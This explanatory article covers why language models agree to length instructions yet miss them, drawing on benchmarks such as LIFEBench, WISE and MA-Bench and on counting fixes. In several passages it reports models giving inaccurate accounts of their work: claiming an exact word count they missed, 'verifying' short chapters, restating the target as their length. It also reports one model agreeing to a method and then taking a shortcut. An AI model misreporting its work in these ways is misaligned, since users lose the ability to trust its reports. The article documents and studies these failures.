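# Why language models acknowledge length instructions yet fail to follow them

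## Agreeing to a length and keeping to it

Many requests to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, include a length instruction. It can set an exact length ("300 words"), a maximum ("at most 300") or a minimum ("at least 300"), or it can be vague ("be brief"). Models often acknowledge the instruction in their text by restating it, accepting it or claiming to have met it, but only checking the finished text can show whether they followed it.

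*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for length instructions, includes an example of a model agreeing to a length and then missing it. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking to expand a five-sentence story about a trip to the beach to exactly 1,024 words. This is a reasoning model, which Anthropic trained to write out its working before the final answer. In its working, the model accepted the target, drafted the story, trimmed it, added to it, recounted, and ended with "Total word count: 1024 words exactly. Perfect!" The story that followed had 1,088 words. Some of the model's tallies were off by one. It counted ten words in "It looked like the perfect day for the beach", which has nine, and six in "Sarah and I exchanged glances", which has five.

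A miss of 64 words in a thousand is small, and many users would never notice it. The "Perfect!" is odd because the final number was still wrong after 5,910 words of working, much of it counting.

### Promises, plans and claims

Acknowledgements differ in when the model writes them, and so in what text exists at that moment.

A model may state a length before the text and then miss it. In an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT failing to to meet word count over and over*, a writer describes asking ChatGPT to expand a chapter to between 1,500 and 2,000 words. ChatGPT would introduce its revision as 2,500 words long, but the chapter would be about 1,200. When the writer objected, it replied with an apology and another chapter of 1,000 to 1,200 words. This is one person's recollection, without a transcript, though the writer checked the counts in Microsoft Word. Models do not always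 agree to the requested length. In LIFEBench, OpenAI's o1-mini answered one request for 8,192 words by stating that the piece was too long for a single response and offering the beginning of a story instead.

Planning the length in written reasoning can work. Asked for 16 words, the same Claude model numbered the words of each draft, rejected two drafts of 15 words, and delivered a sentence of exactly 16, using 466 words of reasoning. Asked for 8,192 words, it planned sections of 400 to 1,200 words that added up to 8,200, but the story came out at 8,961. The reasoning included a long draft, but the model changed the text in the final story, where a character named Maya became Ava, so even a correct count of the draft would not have measured the story itself.

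A claim about length comes after the text ("exactly 300 words"). RidleyRH, in *ChatGPT-4 Failing to deliver requested word counts*, complained on the same forum that ChatGPT "verified" 2,000-word instalments that were far shorter. ~MR, a WordPress user, set a plugin running xAI's Grok 4.3 to write posts of at least 2,000 words. One post was tagged as 2,104 words long, but Microsoft Word counted 1,446. (The plugin may have produced the tag, not the model.) Zhang and colleagues collected such claims under controlled conditions by telling each model to end its answer with the actual number of words and warning it not to simply give the target. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, gave the target regardless of the true length.

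### How an answer gets its length

Models read and write in tokens, not words. A token is often a whole word, and sometimes a piece of one or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the example "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which has nine words and 11 tokens. The gap can be wider. In *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a notebook for OpenAI's token-splitting software, the three words "tiktoken is great!" become six tokens, because the unfamiliar word splits into "t", "ik" and "token", and the exclamation mark is a separate token.

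OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual conversion of 100 tokens to about 75 words of English. By that rule, 300 words should take about 400 tokens, and six tokens should make four and a half words, but the six tokens in the example make three. The true ratio depends on the model, the language and the particular words, which the model has not yet generated when it starts an answer.

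The model then generates the answer in a loop. It takes in the request and whatever part of the answer exists so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Anthropic's *tokens and embeddings* explains that the output is a list of token numbers, which the software turns back into text.

One entry in the vocabulary is the stop token, and the answer ends when the software picks it. Write *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for the probability of the stop token at each step. Along any one course the text might take, the chance that the answer ends after exactly *n* tokens is

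(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ) · *s*ₙ₊₁.

The generation loop does not include a word count. A request for 300 words adds a few tokens to the input, and it can affect the length only by changing the probabilities of the stop token and of the words that lead to a natural stopping point. To comply exactly, the model has to make the stop token likely just after the 300th word and unlikely before it.

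Developers can also set a hard limit on output tokens. Unlike a length instruction, the limit cuts the answer off whether or not it is finished. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), a study of written aesthetic critiques, stated a word range in the prompt and separately limited output tokens. Three verbose models reached the token limit, so their recorded lengths understate how much they would have written.

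The loop has no built-in word counter, but a network might still learn to keep some kind of count internally. Several explanations below depend on whether it does.

A language model writes its text in order, so when it writes "here are 300 words", those words do not exist yet. The only number available is the one in the request, and repeating it is an easy prediction that involves no measuring. The promise then becomes part of the input for every later step and may well influence the length, but no step compares the result with the promise, and the model cannot go back and amend what it promised. If the model plans first, it can at best measure a draft. Only a claim made afterwards can be based on the finished text, and even then the model can copy the requested number from its input.

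### What training adds

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue documents but isn't yet an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into one by training it to imitate example answers. This is still next-token prediction. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that appears in the example, including the stop token at the end. The model therefore learns both style and length from the examples. If they tend to open with "Sure, here is" and run to 400 words, the model's answers will too. If an example responds to a request for 300 words with 340, the model learns to imitate the 340-word answer, because training doesn't check the word count against the request.

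Training leaves a model with a default response length, which it uses when the user doesn't specify one. This default can be far from the length a person would write. The human critiques in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* averaged 54 words, while the models, given no word budget, wrote between 240 and 397 depending on the model and the prompt. But a model can write less than its default. When the prompt stated a range, GPT-5.5 and two other models kept to it in every critique.

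Preference training usually comes next. Human raters or other models compare answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. What the model learns depends on what raters notice. They can judge tone and apparent thoroughness on a first reading, but they have to count the words to find out that a "300-word" answer is really 340.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a reward model on their judgements and use its scores instead. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training then pushes the assistant towards answers that score well, including those the reward model overrates. One such fault is length bias, the tendency of a reward model or a judge to score longer answers higher at equal quality. Equal quality is hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues had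 GPT-4o grade answers from 20 models, instructing it to ignore whether the answers met the requested length. For 16 of the models, scores generally rose with actual length, and for ten the correlation exceeded 0.6. But the longer answers may have been better, so the correlation alone does not show bias. Developers can also do without a reward model when a short program can check the instruction, as it can with a word count. Researchers call such an instruction a verifiable constraint.

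### Five explanations and what they predict

People offer five explanations for why models acknowledge a length instruction and then miss it, and more than one may be true. The explanations differ in whether they imply that responses will be too long or too short, and in what remedy they suggest.

The direction of a miss is a useful clue because real misses go both ways. In LIFEBench, GPT-4o's English answers were on average 12% too long when the target was 256 words and 88% too short when it was 8,192. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) shows misses in both directions even with a five-word target. Asked to name the largest planet, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the six-word answer "Jupiter is the largest planet here." Mistral Small, asked for the square root of 64 under the same style of instruction, wrote "8".

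The simplest explanation is that models cannot measure what they have written. If so, their errors should go in both directions and grow with the length of the text, and an outside counter should fix the problem. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a counter that interrupts the model at the ends of sentences to insert the running total. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses only a prompt, which has the model write countdown markers as it goes. This raised the share of GPT-4.1's English texts that hit the exact target length from 1.9% to 94.2%. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), who include several of the LIFEBench researchers, attribute part of the problem to tokens. They train models to count the words in their own past answers and also reward them for hitting the target length.

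A rival view is that models track length internally but cannot report it or use it to decide when to stop. If so, a probe (a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations) should find the length even when the model misstates it. This view predicts good accuracy while the internal signal is precise, and drift in either direction once it loses precision. Training that ties the signal to the stop token should help. An external counter should help too, but it should also help a model that cannot measure length at all, so its success would not show which explanation is right.

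There is evidence for the internal signal, at least for short texts. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found three attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) whose combined output grows as a sentence nears its requested length. The model almost always hit targets below 11 words exactly, and at 24 words its median error was still under four words. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes heads that together build a running count of the characters in a line.

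If training rewards long answers, answers should be too long rather than too short, especially when the instruction is a cap, a small target or a request to be brief, and they should drift back towards the default length. The fix would be to change the reward, either by removing the length bias or by rewarding the right length directly. According to *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), asking for a word count close to what the model would have written by default often fails to change the length.

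If models have seen few long answers in training, they should make the opposite error and write too little, but only when the requested length exceeds what the fine-tuning examples cover. A request for 300 words should be safe. Training on longer examples should fix this. The LongWriter models, trained specifically for long output, did score better than the models they started from on LIFEBench's requests for 8,192 words.

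The remaining explanation is that models may agree to a length out of a trained habit of speech, whether or not they go on to comply. Preference training would instil this habit because cooperative replies win comparisons. If so, models should word their agreement the same way whether they then meet the length or miss it, and they should also agree to instructions unrelated to length without following them. The explanation doesn't predict whether a text will be too long or too short. An external word counter would fix the length but not the habit of agreeing, which would have to be corrected by training that checks what the model did against what it said it would do. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) measures the discrepancy as the rate of verbal agreement minus the rate of actual compliance. In one of its tests, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten trials to open a set of files one by one,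 and took a shortcut each time.

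## How often models miss the requested length

How often models miss a requested length depends on how strict the request is and how testers count words, so no single figure describes it. An answer of 298 words fails an exact request for 300 but satisfies a cap of 300. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues give for LIFEBench's word counter counts "well-known" as two words, while *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* splits text only at spaces and counts it as one. This difference hardly matters in a long essay, but it can decide whether an answer has exactly five words.

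### Exact lengths, caps and floors

Earlier tests such as AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI added length limits to existing sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues built LIFEBench to cover the full range of lengths, from a sentence to a long story. Its 360 basic tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, consist of 120 questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of documents of 10,000 to 15,000 words. They gave each task ten target lengths, doubling from 16 words to 8,192 (characters, in Chinese), and worded each target in three ways, as an exact length, a maximum and a minimum. They put the resulting 10,800 requests to 26 models in use in early 2025.

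Their first measure, Length Deviation (LD), expresses the miss as a share of the target:

LD = (length written − length requested) ÷ length requested.

If a user asks for 500 words, a 400-word answer has a deviation of −0.2 and a 600-word answer has 0.2. Averages of this number can mislead. A model that writes nothing for one 64-word request and 128 words for another averages zero, which looks perfect, and one enormous overrun can swamp a hundred good answers. The researchers therefore also convert each deviation into a Length Score (LS) between 0 and 100. For exact requests,

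LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short,

LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is too long.

The 400-word answer scores about 37 and the 600-word answer about 67. Short answers lose more because users can trim extra text more easily than they can supply what is missing. Under a cap, every answer within the limit scores 100 and only overruns lose points. Under a floor, only shortfalls do. (The appendix illustrates the exact-length formula with a score of 22.3 for an answer 50% too long. The formula as stated gives 36.8, and 22.3 would need a 3 in place of the 2.)

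Zhang and colleagues report that 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60 on requests for an exact length. A single answer scores 60 if it is about 10% too short or 26% too long, which many users would tolerate. The three models that reached 60 were OpenAI's o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking (61.3) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). All three are reasoning models, but reasoning did not reliably improve scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7, below the 54.3 of DeepSeek-V3, which does not write out its reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 57.6 to 57.8.

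These are some of the scores for exact requests:

| Model | 16 words | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average of all ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 58.0 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
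| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 | 55.4 | 68.3 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |

No model scored above 40 at 8,192 words. Most models' scores fell well before that, but o3-mini's held up until 4,096 words and then dropped sharply. Up to 512 words, o3-mini's English answers averaged within 1% of the target. So at least one model from early 2025 could control its length over the range most people ask for.

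Caps look much easier to follow. Nineteen models scored above 90 on them, but a very short answer also satisfies a cap. GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 on every cap from 1,024 words upwards, but only 1.6 when asked for exactly 8,192 words, because it usually wrote about a seventh of that. A high score on a generous cap therefore doesn't show that a model can control its length. Tight caps are more informative, and models scored lower on them. With a maximum of 16 words, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking scored 84.7.

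The pattern is reversed for minimum lengths. Almost every model met minimums of 512 words or fewer, since an ordinary answer is often that long. At a minimum of 8,192 words, 18 of the 26 models scored below 40. Only six models averaged above 90 across all the minimums.

Results also varied by task and language. Nineteen models did worse on summaries than on any other task. Most models wrote longer answers, relative to the target, in Chinese than in English. At a target of 128, GPT-4o mini's English answers averaged 4% too short and its Chinese answers 39% too long. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform in any particular use.

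### The longest answers models will write

Part of the drop at 8,192 words occurs because the test asked some models for more text than they could produce. The DeepSeek and Qwen models and Gemini 2.0 Flash were limited to 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 English words by OpenAI's usual conversion, so they could not have met the longest English target. GPT-4o could produce twice as many tokens and o3-mini could produce 100,000, so output limits do not explain their shortfalls.

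Zhang and colleagues tested those advertised limits. They asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly as many words as its token limit allowed if that was lower. They dropped the summaries and filtered out repetitive text by hand. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the requested length in the longest tenth of their answers. Only Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B did so in the longest quarter. Among the models that failed, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and some of the Qwen models reached their token limits, while the rest stopped far short.

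Models did worse on exact requests at these lengths. When asked for exactly 16,384 words, o3-mini fell 98% short on average, writing about 330 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, falling 33% short. Some of these answers were refusals or openings that broke off early. Such answers became much more common beyond 4,096 words and made up more than a tenth of the total at 8,192. Refusals raise the miss rate, but they are not cases of a model agreeing to a length and then missing it. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for most models on very long stories.

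### Whether models recognise their own length

None of these scores show whether a model can detect when it has missed the target. Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests on a smaller set of 60 tasks. In the first, models reported their own word counts, and GLM-4-9B-Chat just repeated the target. Most models overshot the shorter targets and undershot the longer ones, and the counts they reported were closer to the target than the true lengths were. For example, a model that wrote 700 words for a target of 1,000 would typically report a number between the two. o3-mini, both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported their lengths more accurately and were also among the best at hitting the target.

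In the second test, the models had to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most kept close to that interval in short and medium texts. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking kept to it at every length tested, up to 8,192 words, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left gaps of 50 to 800 words. The comparison between models suggests that counting ability helps with following length instructions, but better models may simply be better at both.

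### Newer models with token targets

*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reused the LIFEBench tasks to test newer models, but set the length targets in tokens, from 32 to 1,024. It measured each model's answers in that model's own tokens. The scores are therefore not comparable with the original LIFEBench scores.

| Model | Exact, without reasoning | Exact, with reasoning | Caps, without reasoning | Caps, with reasoning |
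|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.5 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 67.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3 on exact length targets. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 35.5, the same as Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning. All of these models scored at least 98 on minimum length targets, so nearly all their errors were overruns.

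Some of the error must come from the unit used to set the limit. *BELLMAN* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of shortening answers when servers are busy, found that Llama, Gemma and GPT models followed word limits much better than token limits. If a model treats a 100-token request as 100 words, its English answer will run about a third too long. The average misses were much larger, between 66% and 135%, though a few very long answers to 32-token requests can raise such an average.

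Reasoning raised the exact scores by 10 to 18 points, but it also increased the average deviation for both Claude models, from 105% to 124% for Sonnet and from 66% to 87% for Opus. Reasoning probably produced more responses close to the target length, along with some worse overruns. The test is good evidence that newer models still struggle with an unfamiliar unit, but it doesn't measure how well they would follow an ordinary request for 300 words.

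### Exactly five to twelve words

Keeping count is much easier in very short answers. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* presents WISE, a test suite of 100 simple tasks, such as naming the largest planet, that call for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The researchers gave each request to 13 models three times and counted every word in the visible answer, including any heading or introduction.

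With the plain wording "Answer using exactly N words", where N is the target, eleven of the models complied about half the time (49.5%). The misses were small: the answers that missed were off by about 1.4 words on average. The researchers then reworded the demand without changing what it required. "Use no word count except N" cut compliance by 30.5 points, to 18.7%. These are the results by model from the run that included both wordings, in percent:

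| Model | "Answer using exactly N words" | "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | "Use no word count except N" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning off) | 63.7 | 42.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.3 | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.0 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.7 | 39.0 | 31.7 |
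| Kimi K2.6 | 37.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 34.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 27.0 | 12.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral Small | 23.7 | 9.3 | 4.0 |

The researchers ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to "none". They don't give a reasoning setting for the other models, but they limited every output to 120 tokens, which would leave little room to draft and recount. The table therefore shows roughly what models do when they answer straight away. The stronger ones could probably do better with time to check, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking hit a 16-word target by numbering the words of its drafts.

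The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which complied less than 10% of the time. Their recorded answers averaged about three words whether the target was 5 or 12. The researchers had not kept the raw responses and could not rule out that their software had lost part of the text, so they excluded both models from the main comparison.

Confusing wording may explain some of the drop, but not all of it. Five people judged whether each instruction required exactly N words. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, yet it lowered compliance by 12.2 points. Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain the drop either. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain request. In a separate comparison of nine models, compliance was 54.9% with the plain request but 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer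 should be exactly N", which is also phrased positively.

The same model could often produce a five-word answer under one wording of the instruction but not under another. DeepSeek Chat answered "Jupiter is the largest planet." to one version and "Jupiter" to the other. At this length, an inability to count cannot be the only problem, because the wording affects whether the model acts on the number at all.

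When the researchers accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time, compared with an average of about 47% for the same six on exact requests. A user who needs a short answer of roughly the right length will usually get one.

WISE provides almost no evidence about acknowledgement. Openings such as "Here is" appeared in fewer than 0.4% of the answers, so most answers that missed the requested length did not acknowledge it first. WISE also covers only English, and its answers are very short, so it is a poor guide to how models handle a 300-word request.

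### A cap of 3,000 words

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on long answers, although it was designed for another purpose. In it, 20 models read a packet of ten to twelve documents and wrote a military planning brief. The prompt capped the brief at 3,000 words and warned that graders would never see anything beyond that. The researchers recorded each brief's length before cutting it. Most models wrote 30 briefs, and three wrote 50.

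| Model | Average words | Shortest to longest | Briefs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 | 30 of 30 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4,569 | 2,781 to 7,610 | 29 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 2,687 to 3,967 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101 to 3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 2,503 to 3,517 | 17 of 30 |
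| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 2,247 to 3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 2,111 to 2,826 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 1,638 to 2,569 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 of 30 |

(A content filter stopped nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs partway, which pulls down its average.)

Across all 20 models, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) exceeded the cap. The models were sharply divided, with seven never exceeding it and eleven exceeding it more than half the time. This division does not follow the company or the model's general ability. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the cap in nine briefs out of ten, while Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same company, never did.

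More reasoning did not fix the overruns. The researchers reran Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. It broke the cap in all 30 briefs both times, averaging 4,922 words at low effort and 5,453 at high. GPT-6 Astra stayed under the cap at every setting.

Staying under a word cap is weak evidence that a model follows length instructions if it would have written that little anyway. GPT-6 Astra clearly shortened its briefs to stay under the 3,000-word cap, since they averaged 7,084 words without it. GPT-5.4 also never exceeded the cap, and its briefs fell from an average of 5,898 words to 2,111. Gemini 3.1 Pro never exceeded it either, but this shows much less because its briefs were under 1,800 words without the cap. They were longer with the cap, so the model may have treated 3,000 words as a hint about the expected length.

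This also explains why a 3,000-word cap caused trouble here when nearly every model in LIFEBench met caps of that size. LIFEBench tasks seldom need more than a few thousand words, but a planning brief with twelve required sections does. The *MA-Bench* prompt also told the models to be thorough, so some of the overruns may reflect a choice between conflicting instructions. The data measure how often models exceeded this one cap on this one kind of document, not how closely they could hit a length if asked to. GPT-6 Astra, which left more than a fifth of its allowance unused, may have stayed well under the cap to avoid exceeding it.

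### "Be brief", "exactly" and the default length

A vague request about length has no number to check, so researchers can only measure how much it changes the length of the answer. Reddy and colleagues had Google's Gemma-3 27B summarise 100 research papers and tried adding an instruction to be "concise". The summaries became shorter, often by a lot, but the user couldn't control by how much. With a word target, the researchers could ask for a cut of 5% or 20%.

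*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports how much of each answer overlaps with a reference answer for ten small open models that are now old. This share rises when a model drops padding, so it measures length only indirectly. A prompt asking for a brief answer raised the share for seven of the ten models, in some cases by a lot (from 21.3 to 41.5 for Gemma-2-9B). It made almost no difference for Vicuna-13B and slightly lowered the share for Falcon-11B and Phi-3-small. A prompt based on the reference answer's length produced a higher share than the request for brevity for all ten models.

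The word "exactly" seems to help. Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of asking Gemma-3 27B for summaries of 100 to 1,000 words, and "summarize in exactly N words" produced lengths closest to the target. They reported that most summaries came close, but not how many matched the target exactly, and they tested only one model on one task. WISE cannot be used to confirm this result because every wording in that test demands an exact count. The position of the number in those wordings made a large difference.

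When the requested length is near a model's default, it is hard to tell whether the model followed the instruction, because the default length varies. When Reddy and colleagues had Gemma-3 27B summarise the same paper 100 times with no length instruction, most summaries were between 25% shorter and 38% longer than the median for that paper. If a user asks for a length inside that range, the model may meet the target by chance, and a failure to shorten the text may go unnoticed.

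The LIFEBench scores are consistent with this. All seven models tested with nine billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored highest when asked for exactly 512 or 1,024 words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, scored 68.3 at 512 words but 47.0 at 16 and 9.2 at 2,048. These models may write about 512 or 1,024 words even without a length instruction, but Zhang and colleagues did not record default lengths, so their data cannot confirm or rule this out.

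Some models can come close to targets far below their default length. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, the models' average lengths fell to between 48 and 118 words when the prompt asked for 30 to 60, though the output token limit lowered the highest averages.

Users can also shorten an answer without naming a length. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Gemini 2.5 Flash made up to four small edits to how-to questions such as "How to cook an omelette?" to get an answer of under 50 words, but it was told only that there was some word limit. Unguided edits succeeded in about a quarter to a third of cases. With a list of strategies learned from earlier attempts, the rate rose to 86% for GPT-5 and 49% for GPT-4o. Some successful strategies set no word limit and instead restricted the answer's structure or changed the question's tone.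 These rates measure how well the edits worked, not how often a model keeps to a stated number of words, but they show that GPT-5 usually gives a very short answer when the question is framed to call for one.

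## The view that models cannot measure what they have written

A model can't stop at a requested length unless it can track how much it has written. If it can't distinguish a text of 300 words from one of 340, it will stop wherever the text comes to a natural end, even if it has acknowledged the length instruction.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from two kinds of experiment. Models often answer inaccurately when researchers ask how long a text is, and they keep to a requested length much better when researchers give them an accurate count. Mathematical work on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, gives some reason to expect both results.

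### Asking a model how long its text is

Xiao and colleagues tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports from the models, with target lengths picked at random between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. Counting the tokens in a finished text should be easier than keeping track while writing, because the model has no other task.

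All three models did well on short summaries and worse on longer ones, and the pattern was the same for words and sentences. Some of the increase in error is expected, because the researchers measured it in tokens rather than as a share of the text. A model that was always 10% out would be wrong by 10 tokens at a length of 100 and by 40 at a length of 400. The growing error therefore shows only that models can't give an exact figure for a long text, not that they lose track as a text gets longer.

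Compliance was better where length estimates were more accurate. Qwen3-8B judged lengths more accurately than Qwen3-4B and missed word targets by less (61 words on average, against 71). But this compares only two models, and the larger one is probably better at most things. The result for Llama is more persuasive because the model stays the same and only the unit changes. Llama estimated words much more accurately than tokens, and on average it missed word targets by 33 words and token targets by 109 tokens, or roughly 80 words. LIFEBench's tests of self-reported length showed a similar link across models.

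Some large models also count poorly. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 30 models a two-part task in English, Chinese and Korean: counting the words in a string of 5 to 254 words, and writing a sentence of an exact length in the same range. People scored 98.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 93.7%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, Claude Opus 4 28.7% and GPT-4.1 20.3%. The score combines counting and writing, so it can't show that failing at one causes failure at the other, but o3's result shows that a language model can do both.

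*From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (Yuan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the causes by dividing the task into recognising words, counting them, planning how many each part should have, and ending the text at the target count. It measured each step separately in four models, including GPT-4o. Counting contributed most to the final error and planning least. The models could divide 500 words sensibly between sections, but could not tell when a section had reached its planned length.

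Newer models still have trouble with exact counts. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested whether 205 models could count identical items in a string, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas. Models typically counted correctly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Across 77 models, turning reasoning on did not change the median limit, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that a written tally helps only if the model can match each number to a place in the text, and identical items give it nothing to match. Words in ordinary prose differ from one another, so models can probably count further in essays and summaries.

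One often-cited type of result, on how well models count the length of a sentence, deserves less weight. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* reports that 11 models were almost perfect on sentences of one or two words but averaged below 20% accuracy at ten words. However, the prompt asked how many "tokens" the sentence had, and the researchers marked the answers against the number of words, so a model that counted tokens correctly would often have been marked wrong.

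### A counter outside the model

Xiao and colleagues then supplied the models with an accurate count, as follows:

1. The prompt gives the target length and explains that a tool can report the length so far.
2. The model writes a sentence in the usual way.
3. Software notices the end of the sentence, pauses the model and counts everything written up to that point.
4. The software adds a short tag with the total, and the model carries on with the tag as part of its input.

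The cycle repeats until the model stops. Each time, the model only has to compare the latest total with the target and decide whether there is room for more, without counting anything itself.

The table gives the percentage of government report summaries that hit the target length. A summary counted as a hit if it was within 10 tokens or 10 words of the target, or had exactly the right number of sentences. The word and token targets ranged from 100 to 400.

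| Model | Tokens, plain prompt | Tokens, with counter | Words, plain prompt | Words, with counter | Sentences, plain prompt | Sentences, with counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9 | 21.4 | 8.3 | 38.5 | 16.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 58.2 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 35.6 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.9 | 41.3 | 14.3 | 43.2 | 46.6 | 80.1 |

Qwen3-8B's average miss on word targets fell from 61 words to 21. The improvement was even larger on short biographies, where the share within 10 words of the target rose from 8.6% to 73.7%. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, benefited least. It hit more token targets with the counter, but its average miss rose slightly, from 58 tokens to 61, so some of its summaries must have missed by more than before.

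The counter barely affected the quality of the summaries, as graded by another model, but it somewhat lowered the quality of answers to everyday questions. Qwen3-8B's score for answers with word targets fell from 8.06 to 7.50 out of 10, and the researchers saw answers that reached the target at the expense of content. They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers, after changing the length in each request to roughly the length the model had written. The score rose back to 8.07, and 53.9% of answers came within 10 words of the target. The same training without a counter got only 24.9% that close, so training alone did not make up for the lack of a counter.

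### Writing the count into the text

The countdown prompt in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* needs no extra software. It tells the model to write a number before every word, starting from the target and going down by one each time, and to stop at zero. The prompt includes this example for five words:

`<5>Hello, <4>world! <3>How's <2>everything? <1>Great. <0>`

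Without the markers, the text is "Hello, world! How's everything? Great." To produce it, the model repeatedly writes the number one below the last and adds a word. It doesn't need to count the words it has written. After the word that follows "1", it writes "0" and then the stop token. The prompt lets the model continue a pattern, which language models do well, instead of judging length.

Other models also improved greatly. On English texts of 1 to 1,000 words, the rate of exact hits rose from 0.7% to 86.8% for DeepSeek-V3, from 1.3% to 78.0% for GPT-4o and from 0.6% to 72.1% for Qwen3-8B. The prompt also worked on news summaries of exactly 120 words, where GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9.8% to 81.5%. Over the full range of LIFEBench targets, up to 8,192 words, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 4.5% to only 39.1%.

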